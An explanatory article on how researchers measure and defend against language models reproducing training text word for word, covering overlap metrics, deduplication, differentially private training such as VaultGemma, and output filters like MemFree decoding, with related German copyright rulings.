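# Defences against verbatim copying of training text by language models

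## Memorised text and how copying is measured

A language model learns from a large body of text, its training data, and produces text by predicting what comes next. Most of its output matches no existing document, but it sometimes reproduces a passage of its training data word for word. Researchers call the ability to do this verbatim memorisation. It can expose someone's phone number or reproduce song lyrics without a licence. Developers and researchers defend against it by cleaning the training data, changing how a model trains, filtering its output, or altering the model after training.

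Testing a defence against copying requires a way to provoke copying under controlled conditions and a measure of how close the output is to the original. The choice of measure matters because a count of exact copies leaves out near-verbatim copies, which are a few small edits away from a training passage. For example, it would miss a copy with one comma moved, although any reader would recognise the text.

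### From tokens to stored passages

Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. (Llama 1, an example in Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, has a vocabulary of 32,000.) A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

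P(v) = exp(y[v]) / Σ exp(y[u]), with the sum running over all tokens u

Here y[v] is the logit of token v. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

Decoding picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Random sampling draws one in proportion to its probability, and top-k sampling does the same after discarding all but the k most likely. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) describe generation as a loop. The model starts with a prompt and an empty continuation, predicts a token, appends it, and predicts again from the longer text.

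At each position in the training text, the training procedure compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the weights (the model's internal numbers) to make that token likelier in that context. Together, most of these adjustments encode general regularities such as grammar, common facts and the layout of a business letter. But the procedure does not distinguish a regularity found in thousands of documents from the exact wording of a single one, and a passage that occurs hundreds of times pushes the weights in the same direction hundreds of times. Cooper and colleagues define memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in the weights such that the model gives them very high probability. The weights hold a memorised passage as a chain of strong predictions, in which each token makes the next one likely, rather than as a text file.

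How probable each token must be for a model to reproduce a passage depends on the decoding method. Under random sampling, the probability of reproducing the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.9, sampling reproduces the passage in about one run in 200; at 0.99 per token, it does so in 61% of runs. Greedy decoding can reproduce the passage at lower probabilities, since the true token only has to rank first at each step, by however small a margin. But if another token ranks first at even one step, the output is no longer an exact match, and the model continues from a slightly different text.

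### The prefix-suffix test

The standard test for memorisation comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They split a training passage into a prefix p and the suffix s that follows it. The suffix is extractable with k tokens of context if p is k tokens long and the model, given p and decoding greedily, outputs exactly s. In their example, the training set contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model completes the prompt "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

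Their main experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (weights), and the Pile, the public 825-gigabyte collection of text on which these models trained. They estimated that running the largest model over the whole dataset would take more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they sampled roughly 500,000 sequences of up to 500 tokens. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly. In this dataset, 50 tokens is about 25 words, well over the length of a typical English sentence. Ippolito and colleagues later reused data from this study with a fixed 50-token prompt and 50-token continuation.

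A model can continue a text correctly without having memorised it, because some text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different scrape of the web. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences correctly, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of comparable size, and its correct completions were largely number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The gap is hard to explain unless GPT-Neo had memorised the text.

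The test has known limitations, most of which lead to undercounting. It compares the output with one particular suffix, yet a model may answer a prompt with a training passage from somewhere else. When the same researchers searched the entire training set for each output, they found 32.6% of outputs somewhere in it for sequences repeated 100 times, while only 15.8% matched the expected suffix. Greedy decoding also follows only a single path, and a later refinement, probabilistic extraction, instead computes the chance of the true suffix. Replacing greedy decoding with a broader search that tracks 100 candidate texts raised the count by just under two percentage points on average, so that choice alone matters little. In one respect the test is harsher than real use, because it gives the model the true opening of a training document, which an outside attacker may not have. The test also doesn't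 measure harm, and the counts by Ippolito and colleagues don't distinguish a leaked private detail from a perfect quotation of a presidential speech.

### What raises memorisation

Three factors stood out in the 2022 measurements, and the extractable share rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each.

Within the GPT-Neo family, the share of sequences that Carlini and colleagues could extract rose by 19 percentage points with a tenfold increase in parameters. The GPT-2 models showed no such growth on the same prompts, which is evidence against the idea that larger models are simply better guessers.

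Models were also much more likely to reproduce text that was repeated often in their training data. Given 150 tokens of context, the GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 53.6% of the sequences that occur 100 times in the Pile. It reproduced some strings with only a few repetitions, but rarely. The rate can be very different for other kinds of model. T5-XL, a model of similar size that learns by filling in blanks, memorised 3.5% of sequences with 100 repetitions, on a version of the test where the model fills in missing words.

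Prompt length accounted for the remaining difference. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The model was the same in both cases, so the longer prompts revealed text it had already memorised. An audit that uses short prompts will therefore report less memorisation than there is. The study suggests that providers could cap prompt length as a stopgap until stronger attacks appear.

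The sample behind these percentages deliberately over-represented repeated text, so it is useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how much of a dataset a model has stored. On a uniformly random sample, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced the end of a 1,000-token sequence 7% of the time, compared with 4% for the smallest GPT-Neo and 2% for the largest GPT-2. From this, the researchers estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable. The rise of 19 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size also cannot continue indefinitely, because a share cannot exceed 100%, and the largest models of 2022 were already more than 200 times the size of the largest model in the GPT-Neo series.

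*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) again found that memorisation grows log-linearly with repetition and model size, across models of about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. It also found that, among passages with few repetitions, models of every size memorised less as intrinsic dimension, a measure of a passage's structural complexity, increased.

### Why exact and near copies matter

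The older worry is privacy. Training data from the web contains names, addresses and phone numbers, and Ippolito and colleagues cite a 2021 attack in which GPT-2 output information that identified people in its training set. An inexact copy exposes a person just as much as an exact one, since a home address can still be read if it is in capital letters or has "Street" shortened to "St." Cooper and colleagues therefore treat near-verbatim copies as posing similar privacy and copyright risks to exact ones.

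GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced on request, sometimes exactly and sometimes with slight changes. The Munich Regional Court essentially upheld the claim on 11 November 2025, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*. The court found two separate acts of reproduction, one in the model, where training had fixed the lyrics in reproducible form, and one in the text delivered to the user. Simple prompts along the lines of "reproduce the chorus" and a comparison with the original lyrics were enough to establish this, so the court did not need to know the training data. It rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words and does not always give the same answer. It also held that the legal exception for text and data mining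 covers assembling a training corpus but not the training itself.

The double finding complicates the design of defences, because a filter on the output can stop only the copy that reaches the user. On the court's reasoning, the copy in the weights would remain, and the order against OpenAI covers both. The judgment is not final. The case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

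The regional court has since made the same point about music. Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* on 31 July that the music generator Suno must pay damages after a parallel suit by GEMA. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work in compressed form with some loss. The comparison implies that an imperfect copy still counts as a copy. The same article reports that this contradicted a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. It is unclear whether other courts will follow the German decision.

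European Union regulation focuses on outputs. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, and they can use a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, states that it and the AI Board have confirmed the code as adequate for this purpose. Measure 1.4 in the copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, observed that the final version drops an earlier draft's measure aimed at memorisation in the model itself. Measure 1.4 doesn't specify the length of passage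 or degree of similarity at which a safeguard must apply, and signing the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law. A developer could therefore satisfy the measure with a good output filter and still be liable under the reasoning of the Munich court.

### Measures of overlap

Below, g is the text a model generated, s is the true suffix, and len() counts words. The same formulas work with tokens or characters, but the scores change with the unit. The running example compares g = "the cat sat on a mat" with s = "the cat sat on the mat".

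Exact match is the simplest measure:

EM(g, s) = 1 if g = s, otherwise 0

The example scores 0 on exact match, as would an unrelated text. Exact match takes little compute, and a score of 1 on a long and unusual passage is strong evidence of copying, but any edit reduces the score to 0.

BLEU, which comes from the evaluation of machine translation, counts short runs of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of n-grams in g that also occur in s, where no n-gram earns credit more often than it appears in s. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

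BLEU(g, s) = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if len(g) ≥ len(s), otherwise exp(1 − len(s)/len(g))

In the example, five of the six single words match, so p₁ = 5/6. Of the five word pairs, "on a" and "a mat" do not match, so p₂ = 3/5. Similarly, p₃ = 2/4 and p₄ = 1/3. The lengths are equal, so BP = 1. The product of the precisions is 1/12, and its fourth root gives a score of about 0.54. Without the penalty, a model could score perfectly by stopping early. The output "the cat sat on" has four precisions of 1, but BP = exp(−0.5) lowers its score to 0.61.

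A score of 0.54 for one changed word in six seems low, largely because of where the change falls. If the model had written "the cat sat on the rug", which also changes one word, BLEU would be 0.76, because a word at the end belongs to fewer n-grams than a word in the middle. Position matters less in longer passages. Texts that have no run of four words in common score 0 however many words they share, so BLEU is a poor guide to short secrets such as a name or a phone number. Ippolito and colleagues weight the four precisions equally and count a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score is above 0.75.

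ROUGE-L rests on the longest common subsequence, i.e. the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. As a recall score it is

ROUGE-L(g, s) = (length of the longest common subsequence) / len(s)

The example shares five of six words, "the cat sat on … mat", and scores 0.83. (Some versions also divide by len(g) and combine the two ratios, which here gives 0.83 again.) *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the recall form because the defences it compares produce outputs of different lengths. Gaps are not penalised, so a long output can score fairly high by matching scattered common words, such as "the" and "of", without copying a single phrase. A simpler related measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared single words and ignores their order.

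Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the longer length and subtracting from one gives a similarity:

Edit similarity(g, s) = 1 − EditDistance(g, s) / max(len(g), len(s))

Replacing "a" with "the" is one substitution in six words, so the similarity is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Counted in characters, the same change takes three edits over a maximum length of 22, so the similarity is 1 − 3/22 = 0.86. The "EditSim" formula printed by Ippolito and colleagues omits the "1 −", so it gives a distance, which is 0 for identical texts.

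Edit similarity handles typing errors and swapped words well but moved text badly, since a relocated sentence counts as a full deletion and a full insertion. At character level, it also falls sharply for changes that a reader would consider trivial. "THE CAT SAT ON THE MAT" has a similarity of only 0.23 to the same sentence in lower case, because only the five spaces match. Cooper and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. A single extra word at the start can shift all the later text out of alignment.

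Two further measures look for unbroken copying. The longest common substring is the longest run of consecutive words that occurs in both texts:

LCS(g, s) = max len(r), over all runs r found in both g and s

For the example this is "the cat sat on", four words. It corresponds closely to what one would mean by a lifted passage, but it reports a single run and discards the rest, so a page copied with one alteration per line looks almost harmless. The accumulated common substrings repair this by adding up all the matching runs above a minimum length:

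ACS(g, s) = Σ len(r), over the separate matching runs r with len(r) > 3

The example again gives 4, since "mat" alone is too short to count. Wei and colleagues set the minimum because a shared "the" is no evidence of copying. With this minimum, however, a text that changes every fourth word scores 0 even though it keeps three quarters of the original in place. They expand both abbreviations with "subsequence", a word that normally allows gaps, but they list LCS under exact match, so they probably mean an unbroken run. Their versions convert everything to lower case and strip punctuation first, which removes the problem with capitals.

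The table shows the running example alongside a reshuffled sentence and a longer copy. In the 50-word copy, every tenth word is replaced by a word that does not appear in the original.

| Measure | "the cat sat on a mat" | "on the mat sat the cat" | 50 words, every tenth replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.54 | 0 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-L (recall) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Edit similarity (words) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
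| Longest common substring | 4 words | 3 words | 9 words |
| Accumulated common substrings | 4 words | 0 words | 45 words |

The last column matters most for defences. Nine tenths of the passage is there, in order, and a reader would immediately call it a copy. Yet its exact-match score is 0, and the longest matching run is only nine words.

Wei and colleagues add two more scores to measure looser resemblance. MinHash similarity turns each text into a set of 3-grams and divides the number of 3-grams the sets share by the number of distinct 3-grams across both. With words as the unit, the running example gives 2/6, or 0.33. Semantic similarity uses a separate model to map each text to a list of 384 numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It can detect a paraphrase that shares hardly any wording with its source. This is a drawback in copyright matters because anyone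 may restate facts, and a news summary in entirely new words may score high without copying anything the law protects.

None of these numbers settles a legal question. Wei and colleagues treat theirs as indicators of risk and note that findings of infringement often need case-by-case analysis. The measures can be even more misleading about privacy. If a person's phone number is "555-6789", a model that outputs "555-6780" is only one character off but has not revealed the number. A model that spells out the correct number in words has revealed it completely, yet it scores close to zero on every measure that compares characters or words.

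## Removing duplicates and training with differential privacy

By 2022, developers had two ways to limit memorisation before a model produced any text. Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data. It takes little compute and is widely used, but it misses many altered copies. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the model. This limits both exact and near-verbatim copying, but it considerably reduces the model's quality.

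### Finding repeated text

Text from the web contains a lot of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) report that one 61-word sentence about wedding ideas occurs 61,036 times in C4, a cleaned collection of 360 million web documents. The makers of C4 had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs, so Lee and colleagues built two more thorough tools.

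Their exact-substring tool looks for any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the tool joins the whole dataset into one sequence and builds a suffix array, which lists every position in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Two copies of a passage begin with the same text, so they end up side by side in the list, and a single pass over neighbouring entries finds every repeat. The tool then deletes the repeated run from one of the documents and keeps the rest. It misses a copy that differs from the original at least once in every 50 tokens.

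The other tool finds whole documents that are nearly the same, such as two flight advertisements with different city names. It compares their sets of 5-grams by the Jaccard index, the same ratio of shared to distinct n-grams that underlies MinHash similarity. To avoid comparing full documents, MinHash assigns each 5-gram a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest 9,000 numbers as the document's signature. Similar documents tend to have similar signatures. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, two documents with a Jaccard index of s become a candidate pair with probability

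P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability rises sharply with s, from below 0.1% at s = 0.5 to about 30% at s = 0.7 and 99.5% at s = 0.8. The tool then computes the edit similarity of each candidate pair and treats the two documents as duplicates if it exceeds 0.8.

The exact tool marked 7.2% of the tokens in C4 as repeated, and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The near-duplicate tool marked 3.0% of the documents in C4 and 13.6% of those in RealNews. Computers had generated much of the near-duplicate text in C4 by filling in templates, and one cluster held 250,933 documents.

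### How much copying deduplication prevents

To measure the effect on copying, Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 and another on each deduplicated version, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. After one pass over the training data, 1.93% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original C4 belonged to a run of 50 or more tokens copied exactly from that data. The share was 0.19% after near-duplicate removal and 0.14% after exact-substring removal. The gap narrowed slightly after a second pass, when the shares were 1.57%, 0.26% and 0.17%, respectively.

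Deduplication also reduced near-verbatim copying but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers gave the ordinary model the first 32 tokens of documents that had duplicates, more than 40% of its continuations had an edit similarity above 0.8 to the original text. The deduplicated models copied less, but they still copied more often from these documents than from unique ones, evidently because some duplicates had survived. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the same three models, suspect that some duplicates will always survive, because deduplicating hundreds of gigabytes requires shortcuts and there is more than one valid definition of a duplicate.

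Models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text as well as the ordinary model, and sometimes better, from datasets up to 19% smaller. Lee and colleagues did not test for possible harms, but they point out that some tasks depend on memorised facts. They also warn that a credit line often recurs across documents, so the tool might delete the attribution and leave the text it credits.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, explain why even incomplete deduplication helps so much. They found that models reproduced a 100-character sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If every tenfold increase in copies had the same effect, the rate would grow with the cube of the number of copies, and deleting half the copies would cut it to an eighth. They also generated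 a million samples from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The ordinary model produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from its training data, and the model trained without exact repeats produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

An attacker who generates text in bulk must also work out which of it comes from the training data, a task known as membership inference. Kandpal and colleagues found that three standard methods did little better than chance on sequences that appeared only once in the training data. The deduplicated model copied less often, but when it did, the best method detected the copied text almost as well as it did for the ordinary model, scoring 0.87 against 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

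Deduplication quickly became normal practice. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), every publicly known larger language model except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either used some form of it or was described in too little detail to tell.

### Single copies and altered copies

Deduplication can at best reduce every passage to one copy, which a model can still memorise. For some passages, a single training step is enough. One example is a standard letter with one unfamiliar name, because the model can already predict nearly everything else. Training for several passes over the data also shows the model the same copy repeatedly. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the rate of reproduction, regardless of how many copies the data contained.

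A passage that looks unique may also have altered copies elsewhere. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such copies contribute to memorisation. They used a language model to write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and planted about half, chosen at random, in a collection of 100 public-domain books. Each planted passage went into a book once in its original form and nine times in altered form. They then trained existing models on the books for one pass and used membership inference to see how well they could tell the planted originals from the passages held back.

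They repeated the experiment with one to ten exact copies, which gave them a scale for comparison. On this scale, an altered copy has a weight ρ of 1 if it adds as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and 0 if it adds nothing. For instance, if nine altered copies add as much as six exact ones, each has a weight of about 0.67. The table gives results for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Alteration to the 100-token passage | Weight ρ |
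|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 10-token blocks shuffled, half of all token pairs reversed | 0.44 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

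Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore have a greater effect than one exact copy. The effect comes mainly from shared wording, not shared meaning. Replacing 15 tokens at random badly garbles a passage but still left a weight of 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases. GPT-4o's paraphrases also kept more of the original wording than Llama's did, which may explain their higher weight. Gemma, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 gave similar results for replaced tokens. These are all small models, and membership inference detects traces of a passage that a model might never output. However, GPT-Neo showed a similar pattern when tested on whether it would produce a near-verbatim copy.

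Altered copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. For 100-token sequences with about 1,000 exact copies, they estimated a further 4,000 copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow a single template. The researchers chose sequences with many exact copies, so these figures do not describe typical text. However, more than 700,000 sequences in the dataset have at least 1,000 copies.

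Deleting exact repeats of 50 tokens is still a common rule. For each such sequence, it would leave about 2,500 altered copies that differ by at most 20 edits, and about 6,000 that differ by at most 30. Deleting exact repeats of 20 tokens would catch more of these copies, but it would also delete much more legitimate text and leave gaps in documents.

*Mosaic Memory*, an earlier paper by the same group (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), examined the Pile, a dataset used in many memorisation studies. Almost 30% of its duplicated sequences had at least one further copy with no more than four tokens replaced. Studies that relate memorisation to the number of exact copies, including the one by Carlini and colleagues, therefore undercount how often a model was trained on something close to the passage.

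### The differential privacy guarantee

Differential privacy does not depend on finding duplicates. Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced the idea in 2006 for the analysis of sensitive data in general. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

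The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, usually far below one in a million. Suppose a model trained without a certain letter would reproduce it by chance with a probability of one in a billion. With ε = 2, adding the letter to the training data can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ, because e² is about 7.4.

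Since S can be any set of outcomes, the guarantee needs no definition of similarity, and the same limit applies to a copy of the letter with three words changed or to a phone number spelled out in words. This is a major advantage over exact-match defences such as MemFree decoding, which blocks stored n-grams as the model generates text.

The usual way to train a model under this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would make the model better at predicting an example. Each step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

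1. Draw a random batch, in which every example has the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately. (Ordinary training needs only their average.)
3. Clip each gradient, i.e. shrink it to length C if it is longer: ḡᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, divide by the batch size B, and update the weights with the result: g̃ = (Σ ḡᵢ + noise) / B.
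5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, which must stay within the chosen ε and δ.

Clipping limits the influence of an unusual passage, and the noise hides most of what remains. The model still learns a pattern that occurs in thousands of examples, because their gradients point in a similar direction and add up to much more than the noise. Private training also needs very large batches, because the noise stays the same size as the number of examples grows.

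Repeated passages weaken the guarantee because it covers one example at a time. If k examples contain the same passage, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the δ term grows as well. With ε = 2 and seven copies, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and the worst-case chance of the model reproducing the letter rises from a few in a billion to more than one in a thousand. Altered copies also count towards k, because the method treats them as unrelated examples. Judging by the SlimPajama figures, k may run into the thousands for template text. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that deduplication remains necessary even with private training. A developer can also change the unit of protection so that everything from one person counts as a single example, if the data records who wrote what.

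### VaultGemma

For years, developers mostly used differential privacy to fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. This approach leaves the original training data unprotected. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that was the largest open model at the time to use differential privacy throughout its training. Its design drew on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *Scaling Laws* shows how to divide a computing budget under privacy constraints. Under those constraints, a developer should choose a much smaller model and much larger batches than in ordinary training.

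*VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences on 2,048 chips. The training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit, so the seven-copy calculation above applies to this model. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in a blog post, also titled *VaultGemma*, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence, but the model can generally supply a fact that occurs in many sequences.

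To test for memorisation, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues ran the prefix-suffix test on about a million training samples, using 50 tokens for each part. They found no exact copies and no near-verbatim copies, defined as those within an edit distance of 10%. All the earlier Gemma models they tested, which were trained without differential privacy, had memorised a measurable amount. Finding no copies in a million samples means the overall rate is probably no more than a few in a million. However, the researchers sampled evenly across data sources and did not single out heavily repeated passages, where the privacy guarantee is weakest.

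The benchmark scores below show the resulting loss in performance. ARC-E contains school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, SIQA covers social situations, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B (private) | 51.8 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
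| GPT-2 1.5B (2019) | 51.1 | 47.9 | not given | 6.0 |

Google's researchers describe VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That is fair for ARC-E and TriviaQA, but VaultGemma scores almost nine points below GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and design rather than from private training.

The largest loss in the table is in general knowledge, and later work found the same weakness in longer texts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write Wikipedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma had probably trained on the real articles but gained little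 from it, since GPT-2 did almost as well and was trained before any of them existed.

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers taught GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model did not learn even facts that appeared that often. These thresholds probably don't carry over to VaultGemma, which can answer some trivia questions at ε = 2 and trained on far more data. But DP-SGD can't distinguish a rare public fact from a private detail in any model, so a setting that suppresses one also suppresses the other.

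In June 2026, VaultGemma was still Google's main example of differential privacy. Sinha (2026) presented it in the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* as proof that the technique works at production scale.

### Private fine-tuning

A model pre-trained with differential privacy can still leak data from later fine-tuning. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, November 2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times. They trained four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on it and prompted them with the text that preceded each secret. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma, which had been pre-trained with differential privacy, leaked 45.8% of the secrets that had appeared 50 times, while Llama 3.2 1B leaked 64.4% of those that had appeared only ten times.

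Noor and colleagues also tested the clipping in DP-SGD without the noise. This helped Llama considerably at ten repetitions, where it leaked almost nothing, but at 50 it leaked every secret. Clipping alone raised Gemma 3's leakage at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%. With both clipping and noise, at ε = 5, none of the four models leaked any secrets at any level of repetition, even when the researchers sampled ten answers per prompt. They found no leaks at ε = 3 or ε = 8 either.

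At 50 repetitions and ε = 5, the formal limit is a factor of e²⁵⁰, which is too large to rule out any leak, yet the private models leaked nothing. Lost ability is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 leaked nothing while keeping an accuracy of 74%, down from 87%, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The other models lost more accuracy on this test. VaultGemma fell from 54% to 32%, about the level of guessing among three options, and Llama fell from 79% to 47%. The leakage test counted only complete addresses and numbers, so it would have missed a secret with one wrong digit.

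The loss of accuracy from differential privacy seems to depend heavily on the task. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared several defences against leaks of people's names from fine-tuning data. Differential privacy again reduced these leaks the most, this time with very little loss of performance.

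## Blocking exact matches while the model writes

A developer whose finished model already copies training text can filter its output, whereas deduplication and differential privacy have to be applied before or during training. The developer keeps a record of the training text, compares the model's output with it, and blocks any match. Ippolito and colleagues built such a filter, MemFree decoding, to see how much an exact-match defence can achieve. It checks each token before adding it to the output, so it can steer the model away from a memorised passage without discarding the whole answer.

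### Rejecting finished output

A simpler filter checks the output against the training data only after the model has finished writing. If it finds a match, it discards the output and runs the model again with a different random seed, repeating until there is no match. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring.

The filter works badly when the model is very confident in a memorised string. If a model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.99, the filter needs about 2.5 runs of random sampling on average to get something other than the memorised passage. At 0.999 per token it needs about 20 runs, and at 0.9999 about 200. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so every run gives the same text and the user never receives an answer.

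Comparing whole outputs also misses partial copies. A model may reproduce forty tokens of a song and then diverge from the lyrics, which Ippolito and colleagues describe as common. The complete output appears nowhere in the training data, so it passes the check.

Several products nevertheless block or stop output once it matches known text. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot can hide suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* for Gemini developers says a response may stop with the code RECITATION because it resembles "certain data". The guide recommends a more distinctive prompt and a higher temperature, a setting that divides every logit before the softmax. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowers the probability of the leading token from 0.98 to 0.87. The advice makes sense when the model gives each token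 of a passage a high probability, because it will probably repeat the passage unless something changes those probabilities.

Microsoft offers a separate service that scans the output of any language model for known lyrics, news, recipes, selected web pages and code. It flags matches longer than 11 words for lyrics or 200 characters for news articles, and the customer decides whether to block or revise the output. Its index of code ends on 6 April 2023, so it can't recognise code published on GitHub since then.

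### Checking one token at a time

MemFree decoding runs inside the loop that generates text. With 10-grams, the length that Ippolito and colleagues chose, each new token requires the following steps:

1. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The filter takes the likeliest token, t, and joins it to the nine tokens before it.
3. It looks up the resulting 10-gram in a stored set of 10-grams from the training data.
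4. If the 10-gram is there, the filter sets the probability of t to zero and returns to step 2 with the next likeliest token.
5. Once a candidate passes, the decoder adds it to the text and the loop starts again.

In terms of the logits y, the rule is

y′[t] = −∞ if the 10-gram ending in t is in the stored set, otherwise y[t]

Softmax turns a logit of −∞ into a probability of zero and redistributes the lost probability among the remaining tokens. The model doesn't need to run again after a rejection, because it has already scored every alternative.

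The filter only has to check the 10-gram that ends in t, because it already checked each earlier one when the model proposed its last token. The nine tokens before t can include part of the prompt, so the filter can reject even the first token of an answer.

Suppose the filter uses 4-grams of words and has stored "the cat sat on", "cat sat on the" and "sat on the mat". The prompt is "the cat sat". The model proposes "on", which completes a stored 4-gram, so the filter rejects it. The next candidate is "by", which is allowed because "the cat sat by" is not in the set. The model can then add "the" and "mat", because "cat sat by the" and "sat by the mat" are not in the set. The output, "the cat sat by the mat", is no longer an exact copy, but it is still a near-verbatim one.

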